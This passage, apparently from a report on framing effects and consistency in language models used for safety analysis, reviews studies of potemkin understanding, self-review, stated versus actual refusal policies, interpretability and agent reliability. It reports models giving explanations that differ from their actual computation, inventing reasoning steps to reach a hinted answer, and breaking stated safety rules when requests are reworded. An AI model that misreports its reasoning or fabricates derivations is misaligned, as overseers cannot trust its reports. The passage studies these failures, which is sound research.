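All these experiments face an objection that psychologists first raised about studies of people. Craig McKenzie, Jonathan Nelson and Shlomi Sher argued that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was full before. On this view, a response that changes with the wording may be a sensible inference rather than a bias.

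A reader can infer a lot from the wording. Suppose that half of the valve batches with a 60% pass rate fall short of the supplier's usual standard. Engineers write "40% failed" about 80% of the batches that fall short and 40% of the others, and they write "60% passed" about all remaining batches in both groups. A reader should then put the chance that a batch is below the usual standard at 67% after seeing "40% failed" and 25% after seeing "60% passed".

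Whether this should change the verdict depends on the rule. If every batch with a pass rate below 70% must be rejected, the supplier's usual standard is irrelevant and both reports should lead to rejection. If there is no rule, a result below that standard might indicate a new fault, which a careful analyst would want to know about. The objection is strongest when no rule is stated, which is also when the models' advice varied most.

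This objection has little force against tests that have a definite right answer, because a questioner's expectations can't change which of two people worked longer or which category the facts of a legal case support. The errors that Shafiei et al. and Kim et al. found are still errors, even if a model made them by treating the question as a hint.

Most of the effect on FrameBench-HPS probably remains a concern too. A person who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be worried, and a model could reasonably respond with more caution. But if the models were only inferring worry, telling them to disregard the phrasing should have stopped their advice from changing. With that instruction, recommendations still changed in 22.8% of comparisons, about three times the rate for repeated prompts. Either the models couldn't set the inference aside or something else was affecting their advice, and neither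 would be acceptable in an inspection.

Incomplete descriptions may explain only some of the results with information cards. "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their two versions of the outbreak may not be exact complements. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had cards describing outcomes in both ways, their remaining gap came almost entirely from the outbreak topic and was no more than three points without it. Incomplete descriptions could explain this, but so could the cards' bias towards the safe option. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini kept gaps of at least 28 points with the same cards, which incomplete descriptions don't easily explain.

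The voting experiment is the weakest of these tests. Its two prompts give the same outcome for each vote, except that the group wording omits an exact tie, but the best vote also depends on what other people will do. If everyone reads the prompt that emphasises saving the group, more of them will probably choose B, which makes B safer. The wording is then evidence about how others will vote, so it can be rational to change one's vote because of it. "Should not" has a similar problem, as Elkins and Chun concede, because it suggests that somebody has already considered the action.

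The remark in the triage study adds new information rather than rewording the same facts. A relative who has been with the patient all evening may have noticed something that the description leaves out, so a small shift in the advice could be justified in a borderline case. The normal laboratory results are harder to defend as a reason to withhold a crisis line.

An organisation can reduce the problem by asking directly for information that the engineer's wording might only imply, for example by adding the supplier's usual pass rate to the inspection form. The model then doesn't have to infer that rate from the wording. If "60% passed" and "40% failed" still lead to different verdicts, the fault is in the model.

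## Does a model apply the principles it can state?

A model that gives different verdicts on "60% passed" and "40% failed" may have no general rule, or it may have one but fail to apply it to one of the wordings. In 1965 Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they actually say, including their mistakes.

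The right remedy depends on whether a model lacks a principle or has it and fails to use it. An engineer who knows that 60% passing means 40% failing, but overlooks it in a hurry, needs a reminder, while one who doesn't know it needs teaching. Similarly, better prompts or training might get a model to use a principle it already has. If it has only a collection of separate habits, a prompt can't get it to apply a principle it lacks, and training may just add more habits. On FrameBench-HPS, telling models to work out both probabilities removed part of the framing effect, so at least some of that inconsistency probably arose because models didn't use a principle they had.

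### Correct definitions, wrong answers

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

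In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme. It recognised that the words didn't rhyme when shown the result.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
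| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate counts wrong answers only for concepts that the model defined correctly. In the classification task, a guess has an even chance of being right, so the researchers doubled the error rate. A score of 1 therefore means the model did no better than guessing, and the 0.55 means that models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that hid the lack of a real settlement. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions S a keystone if, for people,

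f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*.

Keystone questions are ones that people can answer correctly only if they understand a concept. Asking for a definition can serve this purpose because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. If a model has potemkin understanding of a corrosion rule, its ability to recite the rule perfectly is poor evidence that it will apply it.

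### Whether people do the same

People can also define things they can't apply. Many students can recite the quadratic formula before they can solve an equation with it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then classified ten more examples correctly. Larger keystones helped only modestly, but the standard was demanding, since a model that was right 90% of the time would classify all ten correctly in only 35% of cases if its errors were independent.

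The study had no human control group. Instead, the researchers gave examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Their results show that a model's definition of a concept is a poor guide to how well it applies the concept, but they don't show that this gap is wider in models than in people.

The rhyme example can also be interpreted as poor performance, which seems to fit better than missing competence. GPT-4o rejected its own rhymes, so it could apply the right standard when judging them, even though it had failed to follow that standard when writing them.

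To measure how often models contradicted themselves, the researchers had each one write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with 2% or less for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Reasoning made the models more consistent but did not reliably make them better at using the concepts. R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, a conversational model from the same company.

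### Checking one's own work

Many automated systems have a model review its own draft, which helps only if the model applies the same standard when writing and reviewing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each of 3,951 trials, a model tried to produce something with a specified property, then judged whether the result had it. The trials covered 12 kinds of test and 491 concepts.

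In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. Scores are corrected for chance, as in Krippendorff's alpha, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21. Models did much better at giving a valid example of a concept and then recognising it, averaging 0.89.

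A model may score low because it left a correct option in the question it rewrote, or because it learned from exams that "none of the above" is usually wrong, and the score alone can't distinguish these causes. Run-to-run variation also contributed a little. When the researchers repeated 200 trials five times each, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common outcome for their trial.

In the clinical part of the study, Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often each model repeated a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. In the fitted equation, a rise in self-consistency from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by 1.4. A model that repeated 30% of the mistakes at the lower score would repeat about 37% at the higher one.

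This pattern comes from comparing ten models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict more mistakes on it, so the study doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe. Much of the association also depended on one test, in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges that answer. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could look self-consistent and also let mistakes through. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency. Either way, a model's approval of its own hazard analysis is weak evidence that the analysis is right, especially since language models are inconsistent safety judges.

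### Stated policies and actual behaviour

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared models' behaviour with the safety policies they claimed to follow. For each of 45 categories of request, four models answered five questions, including whether they would refuse, what exceptions they made and whether wording mattered. A judge model sorted the answers into types of rule, such as absolute refusal and refusal with exceptions. Mittal then sent the models actual requests in new conversations and checked whether their behaviour matched their stated rules, making 47,496 observations in all.

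| Model | Behaviour matched the stated rule | Refused the original request | Refused a reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 56% | 19% |

The rewordings included dialect, misspellings and translations, which shouldn't affect whether a request is acceptable. The drops are large, though some of the difference may come from how refusals were detected. A program searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any substantial reply without one as compliance, so it could have missed refusals in other languages.

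The reasoning model, o4-mini, followed its stated rules most often, but for 13 of the 45 categories it gave no usable description of its policy. If those categories count as failures, its score falls to 57%, close to GPT-4.1's. Some of its refusals were also requests that the cloud provider's filter blocked before the model could answer.

In one of the worst mismatches, which was harmless, DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytising but complied with all ten, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Its behaviour was consistent, and the mistake was in the stated rule. Mittal notes that the questionnaire may have led models to make more absolute claims than they otherwise would. The audit shows that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, but a model that breaks its stated rule may still be following another one. Training can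 bring stated rules and behaviour closer together, as the *Self-CTRL* method described earlier attempts to do. An organisation that needs a particular rule should still put it in the prompt and test whether the model follows it.

### Reasons that don't match the calculation

Tests of behaviour can't show which rule a model uses, so interpretability research looks for it in the network's internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

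Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The model gave a right answer and a wrong explanation, which is the reverse of potemkin understanding. It may still have a general method. The component that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active on a table of astronomical measurements and on journal citations in which adding two numbers gives the year of publication. One mechanism therefore served several differently presented problems, although it wasn't the one the model described.

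A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer. Researchers found internal signs of the steps Claude wrote down when a problem required the square root of 0.64, but when a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that left no trace inside the network. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to it. An engineer who mentions the expected verdict could therefore receive a convincing derivation of it and be unable to tell from the text whether the model had worked backwards.

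### Signs of a shared principle

Other findings suggest that different wordings can lead to the same internal representation. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany a particular idea. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a preliminary follow-up, reports that the English and French versions of a paragraph shared more features at the last sentence than at the first. The overlap was smaller for unrelated sentences, which suggests that the extra overlap reflects meaning.

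Two wordings can produce similar activity in a model even if that activity doesn't determine the answer. To test whether the wordings share a mechanism, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answers change. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), researchers located a grammatical mechanism in one language and tested whether intervening on it affected other languages. Across 15 languages and four models, they found shared mechanisms for three grammatical phenomena.

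In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) compared prose, computer code and mathematical notation in five small models. They identified ten dimensions of internal activity that distinguished 18 concepts but carried almost no information about whether a concept was written as prose, code or notation. Exchanging only those dimensions between two forms of a concept preserved 90% to 96% of the model's output, while exchanging all the activity preserved 44% to 56%. These percentages alone don't prove that the ten dimensions matter, because a smaller change would normally disturb the output less. But removing the dimensions did disrupt the output, which is evidence that they do.

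The evidence on numbers is less favourable. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares cases in which a model reaches the same number from different kinds of input. A mechanism found for one kind of input produced only 53.2% of its original effect when reused on another, even when the arithmetic operation was the same. According to the paper, two internal states may also look alike merely because the model is about to write the same digit. The internal states for two framings could likewise look alike merely because both lead to "withdraw".

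*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It identifies patterns of internal activity that make Claude more likely to write a particular word later. The researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude answered questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement correctly changed all four answers, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, which would not have happened if Claude had been drawing on four separate stores of facts about France.

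In a similar experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Knowledge of the language evidently reached the output by at least two routes, and the change affected only one of them. Framing effects could arise in the same way, though nobody has yet shown that they do. For example, "40% failed" might trigger a practised cautious reply, while "60% passed" might lead the model to compare the figure with the limit.

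The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds an experiment in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without any interruption, and removing the new internal patterns largely reversed the improvement. In this case, learning to state a principle helped the model apply it, but the connection may not be general. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a single mechanism tracked the context in which a statement holds, such as inside a painting, yet the model used different internal dimensions to reason about that context and to report it.

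### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

The clearest evidence that a model can fail to use information it has comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. Its replies identified 45% of the hazards. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity, to detect hazardous cases. Given one hazardous and one harmless case chosen at random, the probe would score the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

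That figure probably overstates how much information about hazards the model contained. Doctors wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, while the other half were real patient messages and nearly all harmless. A probe that could only tell the two halves apart would score about 83%. The probe was also trained on the doctors' labels, so some of its score may come from that training rather than from information in the model. Still, the remaining difference suggests that the model had information about hazards that it didn't use.

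Making the model use that information was difficult. The best of several attempts to adjust its internal activity corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid four of the 65 correct detections. Another method found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the 20 strongest didn't alter any verdicts. When a model has information but doesn't use it, the failure can therefore be hard to fix, at least in small models and without further training.

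Framing may also act after a model has processed the facts. *Framing Matters* (2026) examined decisions that changed with the wording and found that the difference appeared mainly in the last layers. This would fit a model that understands both wordings but weighs them differently. However, the study used the logit lens, which reads each layer's activity as if it came from the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method's results as uninterpretable in earlier layers, so the study could have missed differences there.

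### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test for a shared principle directly by finding its internal representation under some wordings and changing it under others. Suppose the rule is to reject any batch of valves in which fewer than 70% passed. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Collect cases that an open model judges correctly under some framings and wrongly under others.
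2. Using only some of the framings, find the internal pattern that marks a batch as below the limit. Confirm its role by exchanging it between a batch with 60% passing and one with 80%, which should reverse both verdicts.
3. Check whether the same pattern appears under the remaining framings, including the ones that mislead the model.
4. Make the same exchange there, or insert the pattern where it is missing, and see whether the verdict changes.

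The result could be expressed as

T = (effect under a new framing) / (effect under the framings used to find the pattern).

A value near 1 would indicate a shared mechanism, and a value near 0 would indicate separate ones. For framings that produce the wrong verdict, the possible results have different explanations:

| Correct pattern | Effect of changing or inserting it | Likely explanation | What might help |
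|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Verdict changes | The model uses the principle, but something else outweighs it | Removing the competing cue, or training against it |
| Present | None | The model has the principle, but this wording leads to an answer by another route | Training that connects the two |
| Missing | Verdict becomes correct | The model has the principle, but this wording doesn't activate it | Restating the case, or a better prompt |
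| Missing | None | There is no sign of a shared principle | A separate program that applies the rule |

The experiment would need several controls. The model should answer with codes whose meanings vary from prompt to prompt, so that its internal states don't match merely because it is about to write the same word. Inserting an unrelated pattern of equal strength should have no effect. The researchers should also keep all the wordings of a case together when they divide the data, or the method might succeed by recognising a case it has already seen. Lee (2026) kept wordings together in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, a small study of how Gemma 3 4B represents contradictions and paradoxes. Lee found that a probe could separate coherent from incoherent statements, but stresses that this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

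A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because the researchers might have failed to find the right pattern. Anthropic's method detects only ideas that correspond to a single token, and "below the limit" may not be one of them. A partial result, like the 53.2% for numbers, is also quite possible. It would mean that the framings share some of the mechanism, and engineers would then have to measure how much they share for each kind of wording they expect to use. Anthropic has released its code for use on open models, so outside researchers could try the experiment now.

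## Does consistency grow with capability?

Better models might become more consistent without anyone working on consistency directly. In the experiments with gambles, models trained to reason were much less sensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, which offers some hope of this. If that pattern is general, organisations that need consistent analysis could wait for better models. Otherwise, developers will have to pursue consistency as a separate goal.

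### Two years of models on the same tasks

The broadest evidence comes from the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, which compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent that could use tools such as a web browser and take several steps to finish a task. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and calculating. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the others.

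The researchers ran every agent on each task five times, turning off random sampling where the model supported this. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules, such as opening a customer's account without verifying who was asking.

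Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, which averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The table compares the oldest model with the two agents that lead on reliability and accuracy:

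| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Most reliable agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved greatly, as did compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, barely changed. Agents also did not become dependably better at telling which tasks they had got right. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on that measure, where 0.5 is chance. An engineer could trust such an agent's estimate of its average success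 rate but would have little idea which answers to check.

Some of the gain in calibration may come from higher accuracy. If an agent always reported 85% confidence, its calibration score would rise from 0.32 to 0.95 as its success rate rose from 17% to 80%, even though it had become no better at predicting its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues think newer training methods have also made models less overconfident.

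How far reliability lags also depends on the scale used to measure it. From Claude 3 Haiku to the most reliable agent, the failure rate fell by 70%, while the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by 58%, which is only somewhat slower. The outcome consistency score rose by only 0.03, which is stronger evidence against waiting for more capable models to become consistent.

### What the consistency score counts

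Let p be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. The score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The curve is symmetrical, so a task that fails every time also scores 1.

An earlier version of the study used a formula that gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The formula divided an estimate of the variance by p(1 − p), but with five runs the estimate was always 25% too large, so the score was negative and the program rounded it up to 0. Outside readers found the mistake. Princeton reports that the study's general conclusion held after the formula was corrected and newer models were added.

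Five runs on a question can split only three ways. A unanimous result scores 1 for outcome consistency, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The most accurate agent on GAIA was right 79.2% of the time and averaged 0.84 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Its five runs must therefore have disagreed on between 17% and 25% of the questions.

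The score has two limitations as a measure of analytical consistency. With only five runs, it tends to overstate consistency, because a task with a true success rate of one half would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The score also records only success or failure, so an agent that gave five different wrong answers would count as perfectly consistent. This does not matter for a yes-or-no verdict on a valve, which can be wrong in only one way, but an agent could miss a different hazard in each of five analyses of a plant and still score 1.

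### Small models that fail every time

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the score rates repeated failure as highly as repeated success, and weak models fail the same tasks every time. The researchers make a similar point about the hardest GAIA questions, where some models became more consistent as their accuracy fell.

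In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of the GAIA questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent's.

A correction is possible because accuracy limits how low the score can go. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is lowest when every task has the same success rate, and then equals (2a − 1)². For Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA that minimum is 0.55, while for an agent with 50% accuracy it is 0. The score can be rescaled so that 0 is the minimum for an agent's accuracy and 1 is still perfect:

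adjusted score = (C − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²),

where C is the outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku's score then falls to 0.64, and the most accurate agent's to 0.76.

The same thing happens on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists 20.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.76, while its *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% and 0.80. The adjustment widens the consistency gap from 0.03 to 0.15.

Across all 15 agents on GAIA, the adjusted score averages 0.63 for the seven with accuracy below 35%, 0.70 for the four between 45% and 65%, and 0.78 for the four above 65%. Consistency therefore seems to grow with capability when models get no credit for failing consistently, but the growth is slow and has large exceptions. One agent with 25.7% accuracy has an adjusted score of 0.76. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was right 62.8% of the time but has an adjusted score of only 0.57, and its runs disagreed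 on at least 40% of questions.

GPT-5.5 was much more consistent on τ-bench's airline customer service tasks than on GAIA, which involves searching the web. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists its overall consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. This measure also covers the steps the model took and the resources it used. Customer service offers a limited set of actions, whereas a web search can go in any direction. A hazard analysis of an unfamiliar plant is probably closer to the web search.

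In the Princeton study, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the other models, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. On τ-bench, they were not significantly more consistent.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Reports of what AI can do often depend on the best of several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

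pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ.

τ-bench introduced the stricter measure, as systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* explains. For p = 0.9 and five attempts, the first formula gives 99.999% and the second 59%. More attempts push the two further apart, so a developer can make a model look better or worse simply by choosing which to report.

Average accuracy doesn't determine either figure, because tasks differ. Two agents that are both right 80% of the time could have these results over five attempts:

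| Agent | At least one success | Success every time | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 1 |

The first agent suits a mathematician with a proof checker, who needs only one success. The second suits a safety engineer, who can find out which tasks it fails and not use it for those. The most accurate agent on GAIA falls between the two. Its accuracy and consistency imply that it succeeded at least once on 84% to 99% of questions, but every time on only 59% to 74%.

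Greater capability can increase the number of problems a model solves at least once without much increasing the number it solves every time. If earlier models always failed a problem and a new model solves it once in five attempts, the problem now counts as something AI can do, but it is also a new task on which the model's runs disagree.

### Rewording and model size

The Princeton agents differed most in how they handled paraphrased requests. They coped well with failed tools and altered date formats, but some lost much of their accuracy when GPT-4o rewrote the request with abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments. The most reliable agent on GAIA kept 77% of its accuracy, while another that was right only 34.4% of the time kept all of it.

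These figures compare average accuracy before and after rewording. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the ratio would still be perfect. The paraphrases also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, but its paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

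A smaller experiment, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), looked directly at rewording and model size. It used metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for cases where nobody knows the right output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none, and checks whether the output matches that expectation. The researchers rewrote each of 19 science and mathematics problems in several ways, for example by reordering the facts, adding explanations or setting the problem in a business. They counted a response as stable if its similarity to a reference answer changed by less than 0.05.

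The paper's main conclusion is that size does not predict robustness, and its abstract adds that larger models were more fragile. The most stable of the seven models was indeed a small one, Qwen3-30B. But within the three families that included two sizes, the larger model was more stable in two:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (70 and 405 billion parameters) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
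| Qwen3 (30 and 235 billion) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion) | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The smaller model also does better in the Hermes and Qwen3 families on another of the paper's measures, the average size of the change. The results therefore support the claim that size is a poor guide to consistency, but they do not show that larger models are generally more fragile.

Even the weaker claim rests on a crude test. Two texts count as similar if a small language model represents them with similar lists of numbers, so "the vessel is safe at 9 bar" and "the vessel is unsafe at 9 bar" could easily count as nearly the same. Each model answered each version once, with random sampling on, which mixes the effect of wording with run-to-run variation. De Zarzà and colleagues also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. For agents, *ReliabilityBench*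 (2026) proposes the better criterion of whether two wordings of a request leave the system in the same final state, such as the same meeting in the calendar. A version for safety analysis could compare the final verdicts and the lists of hazards.

### Longer tasks, and the price of reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Its estimates as of February 2026 include these:

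| Model | Succeeds 50% of the time | Succeeds 80% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | about 14 |

Both sides can cite these numbers. In three years the 80% length grew about a hundredfold, so models became much more dependable on tasks of any given length, without any special effort to make them consistent. But the 50% length grew about twice as fast. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that the two lengths used to grow at the same rate and is puzzled that they no longer do.

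METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. Extending Claude Opus 4.6's curve to 99% success gives a task length of about nine seconds. That is well outside the range the tasks can measure, and the true figure could be very different, but it shows how quickly the tasks a model appears able to handle can shorten when higher reliability is required.

The widening ratio may come partly from the test itself. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR later extended the set, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new set still has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, which makes the 50% length hard to estimate. A few odd failures on very short tasks can also pull the 80% length down. A commenter in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around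 4 hrs 49* points to Grok 4, which had an unusually large ratio and failed tasks lasting two seconds and two minutes.

The 80% threshold also isn't a measure of consistency, because it doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability work redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs research of its own, and that waiting for more accurate models is not enough. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Until models reach it, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which an organisation can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each time. The researchers also expect the field to keep producing harder benchmarks, so even the best models will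 always face tasks they sometimes fail.

The argument for waiting is somewhat stronger than this reply suggests, because even accuracy well below 100% limits how inconsistent a model can be. If average accuracy is a, one of two runs of the same task can succeed while the other fails at most 2a(1 − a) of the time. That is 32% at 80% accuracy, 2% at 99% and 0.2% at 99.9%. Harder benchmarks don't change this for an organisation whose own task stays the same. If a plant needs pipe readings compared with a corrosion limit, a model's failures at advanced research don't matter to it.

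However, the limit tightens only as fast as the error rate falls. If each generation of models halved the error rate, going from 20% to 0.1% would take eight generations, and reaching one in 10,000, where the strictest level of IEC 61508 begins, would take 11. Developers who worked on consistency directly might get there sooner, or could at least make the remaining errors predictable enough to guard against. Where a question has no single right answer because nobody has stated the criterion, as in much of FrameBench-HPS, accuracy is undefined, so it can't guarantee that a model's answers agree.

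### What newer models could show

The next few generations of models could shift the balance if researchers keep the tasks fixed. Adding harder tasks with each generation would keep accuracy below 100% and hide any progress on the old tasks.

Waiting for more capable models would look reasonable if the share of tasks on which repeated runs disagree kept falling by a similar factor with each generation, on open-ended work as well as in customer service. Disagreement across paraphrases would have to fall in the same way, with researchers comparing answers case by case rather than comparing averages. METR's two task lengths would also need to stop diverging. These gains would be most convincing in models whose developers had done nothing specific to produce them, though outsiders may find that hard to establish because companies rarely describe their training in detail.

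Separate work on consistency would look necessary if accuracy on the fixed tasks passed 90% or 95% and the remaining errors still varied from run to run. This would show up in the adjusted score, which would stay near its present level of 0.6 to 0.8, but not in the ordinary consistency score, which can't fall below 0.81 at 95% accuracy. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures also matters. An organisation can work around a model that is wrong once in 20 cases if the model flags most of its errors, but if that ability stays near chance, the organisation has to check all 20.

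## Can enough consistency be demonstrated?

A model may be consistent enough for a particular job without anyone being able to show it. Regulators and plant owners need evidence, and the most obvious kind is a long series of tests with no failures.

### How many clean trials a target needs

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

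(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred clean trials support a claim of at most one failure in 100. A claim of at most one in 10,000, the threshold for the strictest level of IEC 61508, requires 30,000 clean trials. A claim of at most one failure in a billion hours requires three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so a claim of one in 10,000 would then require about 47,000 trials.

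Such a test also rejects many good systems. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and a model that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs a model far better than the target to be reasonably sure of passing.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table of this kind from IEC 61508, where it is guidance rather than a requirement. For the strictest level, the table gives 300,000 failure-free demands or three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence. The number of demands is ten times the figure above because the table aims for the lower end of the level's range.

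### Why testing alone falls short

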